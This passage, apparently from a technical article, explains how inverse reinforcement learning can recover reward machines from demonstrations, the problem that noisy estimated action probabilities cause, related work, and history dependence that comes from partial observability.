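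The method identifies the machine's states, transitions and labels. An existing IRL method then fits the rewards, though behaviour still doesn't determine them uniquely. The patrol task has four labels and four machine states, so 16 features, one for each pair of label and machine state, are enough to make any such reward linear.

The proof assumes that the program knows the exact probability of each action after each history. With a limited number of recordings, the estimated probabilities will differ slightly between almost any two histories, and treating every difference as real would create unnecessary machine states. Noisy rewards cause a similar problem for the programs described in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*. The program in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) learns both the labels and the machine from images, but it observes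 the reward at each step, which an IRL program can't do.

An agent's behaviour can also depend on its history for reasons other than the task. Shehab and colleagues point out that an agent may need memory because it can't observe everything. A robot that has found a door locked will avoid it later, even if its goal hasn't changed. If the engineer can tell the demonstrator at the start which doors are locked, this dependence on the past should disappear, but the demonstrator will still need to remember whether it has collected the coffee.
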